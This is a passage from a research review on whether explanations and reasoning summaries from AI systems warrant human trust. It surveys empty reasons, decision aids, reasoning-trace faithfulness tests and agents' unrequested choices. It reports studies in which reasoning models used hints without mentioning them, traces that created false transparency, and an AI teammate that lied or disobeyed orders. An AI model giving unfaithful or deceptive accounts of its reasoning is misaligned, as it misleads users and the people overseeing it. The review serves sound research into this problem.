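Springer and Whittaker describe the benefit of highlighting as limiting the damage when expectations are violated, but if the goal is warranted trust, this looks more like a defect. Without highlighting, people rated the meter lower the more it missed their expectations (a correlation of −0.90), while with highlighting the correlation was −0.18, too weak to distinguish from chance in so small a study. The writers knew their own feelings better than anyone else did, so a miss was usually a real error, and the explanation made people less sensitive to it. Kizilcec's description of the procedure also removed the link between disappointment and trust, but that is easier to defend, because a student who expected a higher grade may have been wrong.

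A larger experiment suggests the same. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) had 218 people judge six job applicants with the help of a suitability score. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how the applicant's grades, experience and skills had affected the score. The charts for the wrong scores contained errors that anyone could find by checking the CV. One chart showed an above-average final grade counting heavily against the applicant.

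People did find the wrong scores less expected, and this statistically accounted for their lower trust in those scores. The charts did not sharpen this reaction, although the researchers had hoped they would. People who saw charts felt they understood the system better, and their own ratings stayed closer to the wrong scores than those of people who saw no charts. When the scores were accurate, the charts made little difference. Hunsicker and colleagues suspect that seeing an explanation convinced people, whatever it contained, but they did not test this.

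Springer and Whittaker recommend that software detect when it has surprised a user and explain itself only then. This is good advice when the result is correct but unwelcome, such as a fairly adjusted grade. But if the result is wrong, the user's surprise may be the only warning, and an explanation could lead them to dismiss it. If software could reliably tell these cases apart, it would seldom need to show the wrong result.

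## Decision aids and empty reasons

Hunsicker and colleagues suspected that seeing an explanation convinced people regardless of its content. To test this, researchers need an empty reason, a statement that has the form of a reason but gives no information, such as "because I have to make copies" from someone asking to use a photocopier. They call this a placebic explanation, after the placebo pills used in drug trials. If it raises trust as much as a real reason does, people are responding to being given a reason rather than to its content.

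### Jumping the photocopier queue

The photocopier comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter sat in a library at the City University of New York and waited for people to put their papers on the copier. Just before they paid, the experimenter mentioned having 5 or 20 pages and asked to go first. Some of the 120 people heard only this request. Others also heard an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The researchers counted the favour as small if the person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and as big if the person had fewer. These are the shares who agreed:

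| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Big favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and colleagues think people respond to small requests out of habit. They hear a request followed by "because" and agree without taking in the reason. When the favour would take more of their time, they start to listen, and an empty reason works no better than giving no reason.

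Popular books and articles often retell this as proof that "because" is a magic word. A statistics blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), shows how little the data support that. With small and big favours combined, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one, so the real reason raised agreement by twice as much as the empty one. The gain from the empty reason is 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11. The gain for small favours alone is more convincing, at 33 points with a standard error of 14. But the theory is about how this gain differs between small and big favours, and the estimate of that difference (33 points, with a standard error of 19) is too uncertain to support it.

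The split into small and big favours is also awkward because it depended partly on how many pages each person had brought, which the experimenter counted only after making the request.

*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1984) reports four studies that partially repeated the copier experiment and did not reproduce its result. Fewer people let the experimenter go first "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick", so they must have taken in the content of the reason. Folkes's requests differed from the original ones, so this does not refute the 1978 finding. Langer and her co-authors replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is surely true but much weaker than the claim that made the experiment famous.

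Even if the effect is real, it may not carry over to machines. Someone who gives a feeble reason for jumping a queue shows that they know they are imposing, and people may be rewarding that courtesy. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes two studies that fit this idea. In one, empty reasons raised trust when people thought a human had given them, but not when they thought a machine had. In the other, empty reasons made human moderators of online comments seem less biased, but did not do the same for AI moderators. In a third study, however, empty reasons made people agree much more with an AI classifier.

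### A salad for someone who dislikes salad

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested empty reasons in a mock-up of a nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to use the app to plan meals for their "mother", who wanted to lose a few kilos. She liked salad least of all, but would eat it if avoiding it affected the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

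Ten people used the app without explanations, ten saw empty ones and ten saw real ones. When the app asked for the mother's age, weight and height, the empty explanation was that the algorithm takes them into account. The real one was that the algorithm uses them to calculate figures such as her minimum calorie intake, from which it creates the plan. This table gives the number of people out of ten:

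| | No explanation | Empty | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Participants trusted the algorithm nearly as much after empty explanations as after real ones, although six strongly agreed that they trusted it after real explanations and only three after empty ones. Their feeling of understanding was at least as strong after the empty explanations, even though these explained nothing. With groups this small, a difference of one or two people means little, and Eiband and colleagues sensibly report only a tendency, without significance tests.

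The "empty" explanation for the salad was not empty, which weakens what looks like the best evidence. Choosing the salad meant relying on the app against the mother's known wishes, but users had been told they would "reach the best result with the recommendation since it was calculated by the algorithm". Only the second half of that lacks information. The first half is a claim that the salad works better than the alternatives, and the group without explanations never read it. The four who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, and three who rejected it said they knew the algorithm promised a better one, so they had read the claim and were weighing it. The claim may also have raised the trust ratings, which people gave afterwards.

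Eiband and colleagues suggest that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. If users who see an explanation trust a system more than users who see none, the difference could come from the explanation's content or just from its presence.

### Why the aid might miss a soldier

Explanations that contain information can also raise trust too far. An early example comes from research on decision aids, which advise a person who makes the final decision. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students judged, with help from an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present in slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an American army base.

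The students at first assumed that the aid was trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. Students who learned why the aid might err did not lose trust this way. They trusted and relied on it more, even when the trust was unwarranted.

Dzindolet and colleagues treated trust and reliance as separate outcomes. They also called for valid and reliable self-report measures of trust, which suggests some caution about their trust result.

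An explanation of this kind should help people judge when to trust an aid, but only if they can tell which slides it is likely to get wrong. If an aid tends to mistake man-shaped shadows for soldiers, a user who knows this can discount its alarms in patchy shade and accept them elsewhere. But it is hard to tell which slides are risky when the soldiers blend into the background. A user who cannot tell may treat the explanation as an excuse for the errors and conclude that the aid is sound.

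The explanation raised students' trust in an aid regardless of how reliable the aid was. This helped when they would otherwise have trusted a good aid too little, but it could also lead them to trust an aid more than it deserved. Springer and Whittaker's highlighted words had a similar effect years later, making people less sensitive to an emotion meter's errors.

### When the content makes a difference

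In several other experiments, people did respond to what an explanation said. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert tested 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 on Wiski, a website that recommends maths exercises. One group read that an exercise matched their level, saw how many attempts they would probably need, and got a chart of how many attempts their peers had needed. Another group read that the site recommended the exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". A third read only that the exercise was recommended.

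After five exercises, pupils who had seen the real explanations trusted the site more than either of the other groups did, on a score that combined ratings of its competence, honesty, transparency and other qualities. Trust did not differ significantly between pupils who saw the empty explanation and those who saw no explanation, though the empty-explanation group gave the lowest median ratings for competence and integrity. The real explanations had no significant advantage on a single question about whether pupils trusted the recommendations. With about a dozen pupils in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the empty explanation, but it should have detected one as large as the effect in the nutrition app.

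*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) also tested random explanations. People worked with classifiers, programs that assign labels, which were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some classifiers came with explanations that reflected how they worked, and others came with random ones. Neither kind raised people's stated trust in any of the classifiers, and explanations lowered trust in the best one. People distrusted the worst classifier whatever explanation came with it. The content of the explanations mattered most for the middle classifier, where people's behaviour showed the most trust when the explanations were faithful and the most mistrust when they were random.

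*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) also measured what people did. It compared counterfactual explanations that give a single value that would have changed the outcome with ones that give a range of such values. People relied on the AI significantly more when given ranges than when given no explanation. Single values shifted reliance in the same direction, but not significantly. The effect of the ranges vanished when the researchers hid key facts about the case, which suggests that the mere presence of an explanation did not cause it.

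In an experiment with 156 participants, an AI teammate's explanation helped trust when the teammate had disobeyed an order and hurt trust when it had lied. If only the presence of an explanation mattered, it should have affected trust in the same direction both times. A plausible reason for the difference is that disobeying an order can be justified, whereas a person who has just caught a teammate lying has grounds to doubt its explanation as well.

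### Learning from a reason without rating it higher

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski and colleagues measured what people learn from an explanation separately from how much they like it. The 189 participants chose the best ages for imaginary Americans to start drawing Social Security, the state pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the right answer. A third also read an empty reason, such as that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". Another third read a useful one, such as that this person has a long lifespan and should therefore file later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then did ten more cases without help, for a bonus that depended on accuracy.

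| | No reason | Empty | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the test (years) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

People who had read useful reasons made significantly smaller errors than those who had read empty ones, and earned significantly larger bonuses than either of the other groups. Yet people who had read useful reasons and people who had read empty ones were equally satisfied with the agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, and did not differ significantly in how much they said the explanations had helped them.

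People given empty reasons were about as satisfied with the practice session as people given none, although the researchers had also expected them to be more satisfied. An earlier chess experiment by the same team, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), had the same outcome. Learners were similarly satisfied whether they read useful reasons, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous", or no explanation. But those who had read the useful reasons scored significantly higher in a later test than those who had read the empty ones.

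Neither experiment measured trust, which is different from satisfaction with a tutor. Still, the results are a problem for anyone who judges explanations by questionnaire. People had evidently read the useful reasons, since they learned from them, but their ratings did not reflect this.

By contrast, participants in a study by Kopecka, Such and Luck gave a household robot's explanations lower ratings when they merely restated the action. These participants rated the explanations directly, whereas each person in the pension and chess experiments saw only one kind of explanation and then rated the agent that gave it. People may easily recognise an empty reason when they are looking for one but hardly notice it when they are busy with a task.

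### "Why this analysis"

Many people do not notice an explanation when they are shown one. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, had 270 Reddit users install a browser extension that showed an AI assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. For some users the assistant only summarised the post, while for others it also tagged the topic and checked the facts. About half of each group also saw a panel headed "Why this analysis", with a brief rationale for the assistant's output.

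The rationale did not make the assistant seem more intelligent. The estimated effect was slightly negative and far from significant (p = 0.77). Nor did the rationale reliably raise any of the three kinds of trust measured: trust in the assistant's ability, its integrity and its goodwill towards the user. The effect on trust in its goodwill came closest (p = 0.021), but it was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

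Only 104 of the 138 people shown the panel later reported that the assistant had given any explanation. Inattention on this scale would shrink a real effect by a quarter or more, but it cannot explain the result on intelligence, because there was no positive effect to shrink.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that adding any reason makes an assistant look cleverer or more trustworthy. It does not compare a good reason with an empty one, because the rationale had content. The setting may also have made an effect unlikely, since people saw one post and had no decision to make with the assistant's help.

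### Inattention or a general weakness

Empty reasons may succeed because people skim when little depends on the answer. Developers could find this reassuring, because people would then read the reasons properly when a decision mattered. A more worrying view is that people treat explanations as a sign of competence whatever the stakes. The position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) takes this view, quoting an earlier finding that "explanations are interpreted as a general signal of competence" and can increase over-reliance just by being there.

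Inattention explains less than it seems to. An empty reason works in the way Langer and colleagues describe only if people notice the "because" and ignore what follows. A Reddit user who overlooks the whole panel misses the "because" too, so the panel should have no effect. The people planning the mother's lunch had little at stake, but they could say what the app had promised them and why they had accepted or refused it. The pupils on the maths site also had little at stake, and one admitted to not really reading the explanation, yet the empty reason brought no benefit there. In the pension experiment, people had money at stake in what they learned and still rated the agent no higher for useful reasons.

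The badge theory does not easily explain the results from the same maths pupils, or why random explanations did not reduce people's distrust of a bad classifier. Some of the evidence for it also concerns persuasive arguments for wrong answers. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent rationales from the language model GPT-4 led people to defer to wrong recommendations. The stakes in neuroradiology are high, so this deference is hard to attribute to indifference. But the rationales were full of content, so the study did not test empty reasons.

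Two other recent results support the badge theory less than they appear to. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that trust rose whether people got explanations as rules, pictures or ordinary language. This shows that format made little difference, but no group got an empty explanation, so it doesn't show whether content mattered. Trust was compared with an earlier phase without explanations, and people also felt more familiar with the system by the end, so some of the rise may have come from practice. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) did include an empty control, and concludes that the presence of text raised confidence in an energy forecast regardless of what the text said. However, its readers were language models standing in for people, so the finding is a warning to developers who have one model check another's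 reasons but only weak evidence about human users.

So the claim that any reason will do is too strong, even when the stakes are low. Whether people have another way to judge the system seems to matter more. When a classifier is nearly always wrong, people notice, and no explanation makes them trust it. The users of the nutrition app never found out whether the salad would help the mother lose weight, and the students looking for soldiers faced slides chosen to be hard, so both had more reason to rely on what the system told them. This is a conjecture, because the experiments differ in many other ways.

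Eiband and colleagues proposed repeating their experiment with high-risk decisions, such as medical ones. If empty reasons no longer raised trust there, inattention would be the better explanation. If they still did, the result would considerably strengthen the badge theory, especially if some of the recommendations were wrong and only some participants could check them.

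## Language models that show a summary of their reasoning

Many current language models write out a reasoning trace, sometimes thousands of words long, before they answer. Users typically see the answer with a short summary of the reasoning. The summary is in plain language and appears to come from the process that produced the answer, so it looks like a better reason than most of those in the earlier experiments. But people tend to ask a model questions they cannot answer themselves. Like the users of the nutrition app, they may have little besides the summary to help them decide whether to accept the answer.

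### What a summary leaves out

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold their models' reasoning traces and show users what appears to be a summary. DeepSeek gives access to the full trace of its R1 model.

Developers have given different reasons for showing or hiding a model's full reasoning traces. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the full traces, citing user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor them. A trace is more useful for monitoring if the company has not trained the model to make it presentable, but the company may then not want customers to read it. Anthropic at first showed traces in full. It did so with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, partly to help users understand and check the answers, and warned that a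 trace might not reflect what went on inside the model.

Palod and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, condense each of R1's reasoning traces to under 250 words. A calculus problem from their experiment shows what a summary can lose. R1 solves the problem with a shortcut that works only for certain functions. Its trace contains the shortcut, a question about whether it is always valid, and a fresh derivation as a check. The summary keeps the shortcut but omits the question and the derivation, and it replaces a long stretch of working with "after performing the necessary calculations". The answer is right, but if those calculations had contained an error, a reader could not have found it from the summary.

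### Testing whether a trace is faithful

Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, so they easily produce explanations that sound like human reasoning. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that such explanations can be convincing without being faithful.

Researchers cannot look up a language model's reasons as they can a BDI agent's, so they change the model's input and check whether its output changes. In the best-known test, they ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention it. The same test would work on the travel assistant. Suppose it books the 11:40 flight only when the website labels that flight a "partner fare", but its trace mentions only the 9:00 flight's short connection in Detroit. The connection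 may be a good reason to avoid the 9:00 flight, but the trace omits the label, which determined the booking.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and the percentages may not hold for their successors. The test also checks only whether a trace mentions the hint, and the trace may still omit other influences. A model can follow a hint without much reasoning, so traces may be more faithful on problems that the model can solve only by working through the steps.

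Another approach is to look for mistakes in the trace that should have made the answer wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models reaching correct answers despite errors in their intermediate steps, which suggests that some of the computation was missing from the text. It warns that traces may create "a false sense of transparency", especially when the stakes are high.

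A summary adds another source of error. If the assistant's trace did mention the partner fare but the summary left it out, the user would be misinformed even though the trace was faithful. Users are unlikely to notice either failure. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one explanation at a time rated answers equally trustworthy whether the explanations were genuine or unfaithful.

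An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. A reader who can follow a valid proof can see that the theorem is true, even if the model found the answer some other way. Testing whether traces and summaries are faithful therefore doesn't establish whether they help people judge answers, which needs its own experiments.

### Exam answers that people could not check

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who knew enough to read an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each of them eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement, on top of a $3 fee.

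The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the full trace, and a third saw the summary. The fourth read a one-sided explanation written after the fact by a different model, DeepSeek V3, which was told to explain why the answer was correct even when it was not. The last group read arguments for and against the answer, also written by V3.

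| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Write *r* for the share of right answers that people accept and *w* for the share of wrong ones. Because half the answers were wrong,

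false trust = *w* / (*r* + *w*).

For the trace, this gives 54 / (75 + 54) = 54/129, or about 42%. Someone who accepted every answer would score 50%, and someone who flipped a coin would average the same. The group that saw only the answers did barely better than 50%.

False trust can fall even when people are no better at catching mistakes. People with the trace accepted wrong answers almost exactly as often as people with the answer alone. Their false trust was five points lower only because they accepted more of the right answers. The measure also depends on how often the model is wrong. If *q* is the share of its answers that are wrong, the general formula is

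false trust = *qw* / (*qw* + (1 − *q*)*r*).

If people who saw the trace behaved the same way towards a better model that was wrong only one time in ten, their false trust would drop from 42% to about 7%, but they would still accept 54% of its wrong answers. A low false-trust figure for a good model would therefore be weak evidence that its users were watchful.

### The headline and the figures

Palod and colleagues describe traces and after-the-fact explanations as "persuasive but not informative" in their abstract, and say in their introduction that these significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation. In the paper's tables, however, false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. They attribute that result in a footnote to the participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but the other groups had the same limitation.

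Only the one-sided explanation led people to accept more wrong answers than they did when shown the answer alone, by about four points. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones, as one would hope from an informative explanation. People accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones both with the summary and with the arguments for and against, although the paper describes the arguments as the only condition with this result.

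These differences are uncertain. The paper's significance tests compare each condition only with the one that gave arguments for and against, so they don't show whether the trace, the summary or the one-sided explanation differed from the answer alone. A rough calculation from the published percentages, treating every judgement as independent, gives the trace's effect a standard error of about 7 points on both right and wrong answers. The trace's 15-point gain on right answers is about twice that. The trace may have made people accept wrong answers ten points more or less often without the experiment detecting it. Palod's warning that traces hide errors could still be correct, but this experiment supports it only weakly.

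### Arguments for and against

V3 wrote up to 250 words on each side without being told whether the answer was right. For the calculus problem, its case against the answer lists things that could have gone wrong. For example, if one step had come out as −1 instead of 1, the correct option would have been B. V3 correctly finds no mistake, but the list shows a reader which steps to check, which the one-sided explanation did not need to include.

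People who read arguments on both sides accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as people who saw only the answer, so the arguments did not make them more suspicious in general. But they accepted slightly more of the right answers and slightly fewer of the wrong ones.

The clearest result is that when the answer was wrong, the odds of accepting it were 1.73 times higher with the one-sided explanation than with the balanced one (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.70, *p* = 0.017). The balanced explanation did not significantly reduce acceptance of wrong answers compared with the answer alone (*p* = 0.156), the trace (*p* = 0.139) or the summary (*p* = 0.474).

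Overall accuracy was 60.4% for people who read both sides and 53.1% for those who saw only the answer. This difference was significant in the main analysis (*p* = 0.032), but a simpler comparison in the same appendix gives a confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0 points, which includes zero. People who saw the trace were just as accurate as those who read both sides.

The arguments may also do some harm. Before seeing each answer, participants reported whether they knew how to solve the problem. When they thought they knew the answer immediately, they judged R1's answers correctly 80.0% of the time with the answer alone and 61.5% of the time with arguments on both sides. Participants were chosen because they couldn't solve these problems, so probably few of the problems seemed this easy to them, and chance may explain the gap. Still, reading a list of possible mistakes could well lead someone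 to abandon a correct opinion.

When participants said they could not solve the problem at all, accuracy was highest (58.9%) and false trust lowest (43.9%) with the trace. The balanced arguments did nearly as well on both measures. This again conflicts with the claim in the paper's introduction that the balanced arguments help most when people are not confident of solving the problem themselves.

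### The explanation that felt most helpful

After judging each answer, participants reported whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached it. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the arguments for and against, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. The rate for the arguments for and against differed significantly from each of the other three.

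This ranking is nearly the reverse of one based on what people were asked about. V3 wrote its explanations from the problem and R1's answer, without R1's trace, so it had no information about how R1 reached that answer. R1 generated the trace on the way to the answer, though the trace may not be faithful. People still found it the least helpful. They were probably responding to how easy each text was to follow, since a trace wanders and repeats itself, while V3's explanations read like worked solutions in a textbook.

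This is evidence against the idea that reasons make an agent understandable, at least if we measure understanding by users' own reports. It also gives developers an awkward incentive, because users accepted the most wrong answers with the explanation they found most helpful.

People accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they called the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they called it unhelpful. Palod and colleagues infer that a trace that seems helpful convinces people that the answer is right. But judging the answer could also have affected how people rated the trace, because they were asked about helpfulness afterwards. A person who has just rejected an answer is unlikely to praise the reasoning behind it.

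The published percentages also imply that people found the trace helpful for 62 of 100 right answers and 51 of 100 wrong ones. So their reactions may have been weakly related to the trace's quality.

### Puzzles in pictures and puzzles in words

The value of a written explanation may depend on whether people can compare it with the question. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with science and engineering students, two with visual puzzles and one with verbal logic. The students earned money for correct answers.

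In the first experiment, 27 students worked on puzzles where they had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their own answer after each. The explanation was either a written rationale or a heat map showing which parts of the picture had most affected the AI's choice.

| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1–5) |
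|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With an explanation too | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. Showing the answer first separated the two effects, although with 27 students the experiment could have missed a small gain in accuracy from the explanation.

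In the second experiment, 100 students each solved ten such puzzles, and the AI was right on six of them. Cohen and colleagues recorded how often students agreed with the AI when it was right, and how often they found the correct solution when it was wrong, which they call error recovery. Students recovered least often when they saw written explanations (16.2%) and most often when they saw the probability that the AI assigned to each option (37.5%). The differences fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.055), and none of the added information improved accuracy compared with showing the AI's answer alone.

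The third experiment used ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and its results were very different. Eighty students saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were again right. Some also saw ChatGPT-5's explanation, a human expert's explanation or the model's probabilities.

| What students saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Correct overall |
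|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations were significantly more accurate than any other group, and they scored higher than the model, which got 60% right. They accepted more of the model's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. This is the strongest evidence so far that a model's reasons can support warranted trust, because persuasion alone would not have helped students correct the model.

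The paper prints the same test statistic for accuracy and for error recovery, almost certainly a copying mistake, so it is unclear whether the difference in recovery was significant. The gain over showing the answer alone was 20 points, with a standard error of about 7 if we treat the students' answers as independent, so it is probably real. The students still failed to correct more than half of the model's mistakes.

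Cohen and colleagues suggest that the explanations worked for the LSAT because they were in the same medium as the questions. A student can compare a sentence about an argument directly with the argument, but has to turn a sentence about nested shapes into a picture first. This is plausible, but the experiments also used different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations for the visual puzzles and needed help counting the shapes in some of them, so those explanations may have been worse.

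Summaries looked less promising in a larger experiment on verbal logic. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues had 559 people solve ten LSAT-style problems with only the AI's answer, with a full reasoning trace before the answer, or with a summary of the reasoning beside the answer. People with summaries performed about as well as people with the answer alone.

These results may conflict because people read different kinds of text. Cohen's students saw an explanation ChatGPT-5 had written for a reader, while a summary condenses text the model produced to work out its answer. This is only a guess without an experiment that compares the two on the same questions.

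### Contradictions, sources and confident wording

People cannot easily tell from an explanation's tone whether it is right. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people who read language models' default explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. The gap between perceived and actual accuracy narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence.

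In *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) looked for features of a model's responses that might make people more cautious. They first watched people think aloud while using a language model to answer factual questions, then tested the most promising features on 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

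The finding about contradictions is relevant to the choice between traces and summaries. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* notes that reasoning traces naturally contain inconsistencies and signs of uncertainty, because the model checks itself as it goes. A summary that leaves these out, as the one for the calculus problem did, may remove the cues that would have made a reader suspicious. Palod's results show no sign of this harm, since people accepted slightly fewer wrong answers with the summary than with the trace. But the difference was only three points, and nobody has yet tested the idea directly by removing the doubts from a trace and changing nothing else.

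In *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), 68 people checked facts with the help of a model's reasoning. The researchers varied whether the reasoning was correct and whether it came with a statement of certainty or uncertainty. Correct reasoning and statements of certainty both raised people's trust. A model's expressed certainty is useful only if it is lower when the model is likely to be wrong.

Explanations that argue for a prediction seem especially risky. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations from a language model raised people's reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and sometimes more. The explanations did not improve people's accuracy. Decisions took longer, and fewer people outperformed the AI when given persuasive explanations than when given neutral ones or the prediction alone.

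The same may be true of people who assess real proposals. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a study of evaluators who screened entries to a competition run by MIT Solve, which supports projects with a social purpose. A bare recommendation from a language model improved the evaluators' decisions. When the same recommendation came with a narrative explanation, the evaluators followed it more often but decided no better than they would have without it.

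### How to lay the reasoning out

A developer who decides to show some reasoning must also choose a format. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats, all generated by GPT-5, with 50 people recruited in university classes. They inserted a single mistake into some of the texts and asked participants to find it, to measure how well people could check the reasoning. A false alarm was a report of a mistake in a text that had none.

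| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Found the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Step by step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Step by step, chosen by vote from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but are better at checking plain step-by-step reasoning. The evidence for the preference is weaker, since the most popular format beat the step-by-step one by only 13 votes to 11. Participants also rated the step-by-step format highest for ease of understanding and for how much they would rely on it, so their preferences were not far from what helped them check the reasoning.

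The comparison of false alarms is fragile because each person checked each format on only one problem, so the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% reflects only a few people's answers. The gap in finding mistakes is larger. People missed the mistake or picked the wrong step more than 40% of the time when they saw a plan followed by a solution, but almost never when they saw plain steps. About two in five people did not recognise any shift in the reasoning even when the format separated the plan from its execution.

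Participants thought that the series of smaller problems made mistakes easiest to locate, and they located 90.5% of them with that format. Lim and colleagues emphasise that participants also raised the most false alarms with it. Whether locating mistakes matters more than avoiding false alarms depends on the use. A false alarm takes up some of a user's time if they can look the matter up, but it may lead them to reject a correct answer if they can't.

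### Disputing and checking in real conversations

In all these experiments, the researchers asked people to judge an answer or reach a decision, which no one asks ordinary users to do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations with chatbots. It used a language model to classify whether each user's next message accepted the answer by moving on, checked it by asking something like "What is your source?", or challenged it by offering a correction.

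In exchanges where the chatbot had made a checkable claim, users checked or challenged it 28.7% of the time. Nearly a third of the chatbots' answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a written web address, so users had little to check the claims with.

When people were looking for information, visible reasoning was more strongly associated with challenging the answer than with checking it. The reasoning may give users something specific to dispute, such as a wrong assumption about what they meant. Alternatively, people may turn on the reasoning display for harder questions, where the model makes more mistakes. The records are not enough to distinguish these explanations or to tell whether the users who objected were right. They also leave out checks that users made elsewhere without mentioning them, so they probably understate how much people check.

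## Agents that carry out tasks on a user's computer

A user can reject a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but an agent that uses websites, files and email may have paid for something or written to someone before the user sees any result. The user therefore has to judge what the agent did as well as what it reports. Much of what it did will involve choices the user never mentioned, because no request covers everything a task requires.

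### Choices nobody asked for

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher planning a class trip to an aquarium. The teacher asks an agent what tickets would cost for six adults and 50 children aged seven to nine, giving the ages because children probably pay less. The teacher goes through the agent's steps, sees that the price it found matches the website and fits the budget, and tells it to buy the tickets. On the day of the trip, the aquarium charges extra because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state and bought residents' tickets.

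The price was correct for the task the teacher had described, but wrong for this class. The teacher had checked more carefully than most people would. But a record of an agent's steps lists only what the agent did, so the reader has to notice which steps could have gone differently.

Whether a short reason would have helped depends on which choice it explained. If the agent had said that it chose youth tickets because the children were under ten, that would have been true, but the teacher would still have known nothing about residency. If it had said that it chose the residents' price because the school was in the state, the teacher would have learned of a choice they didn't know existed and could have corrected it at once.

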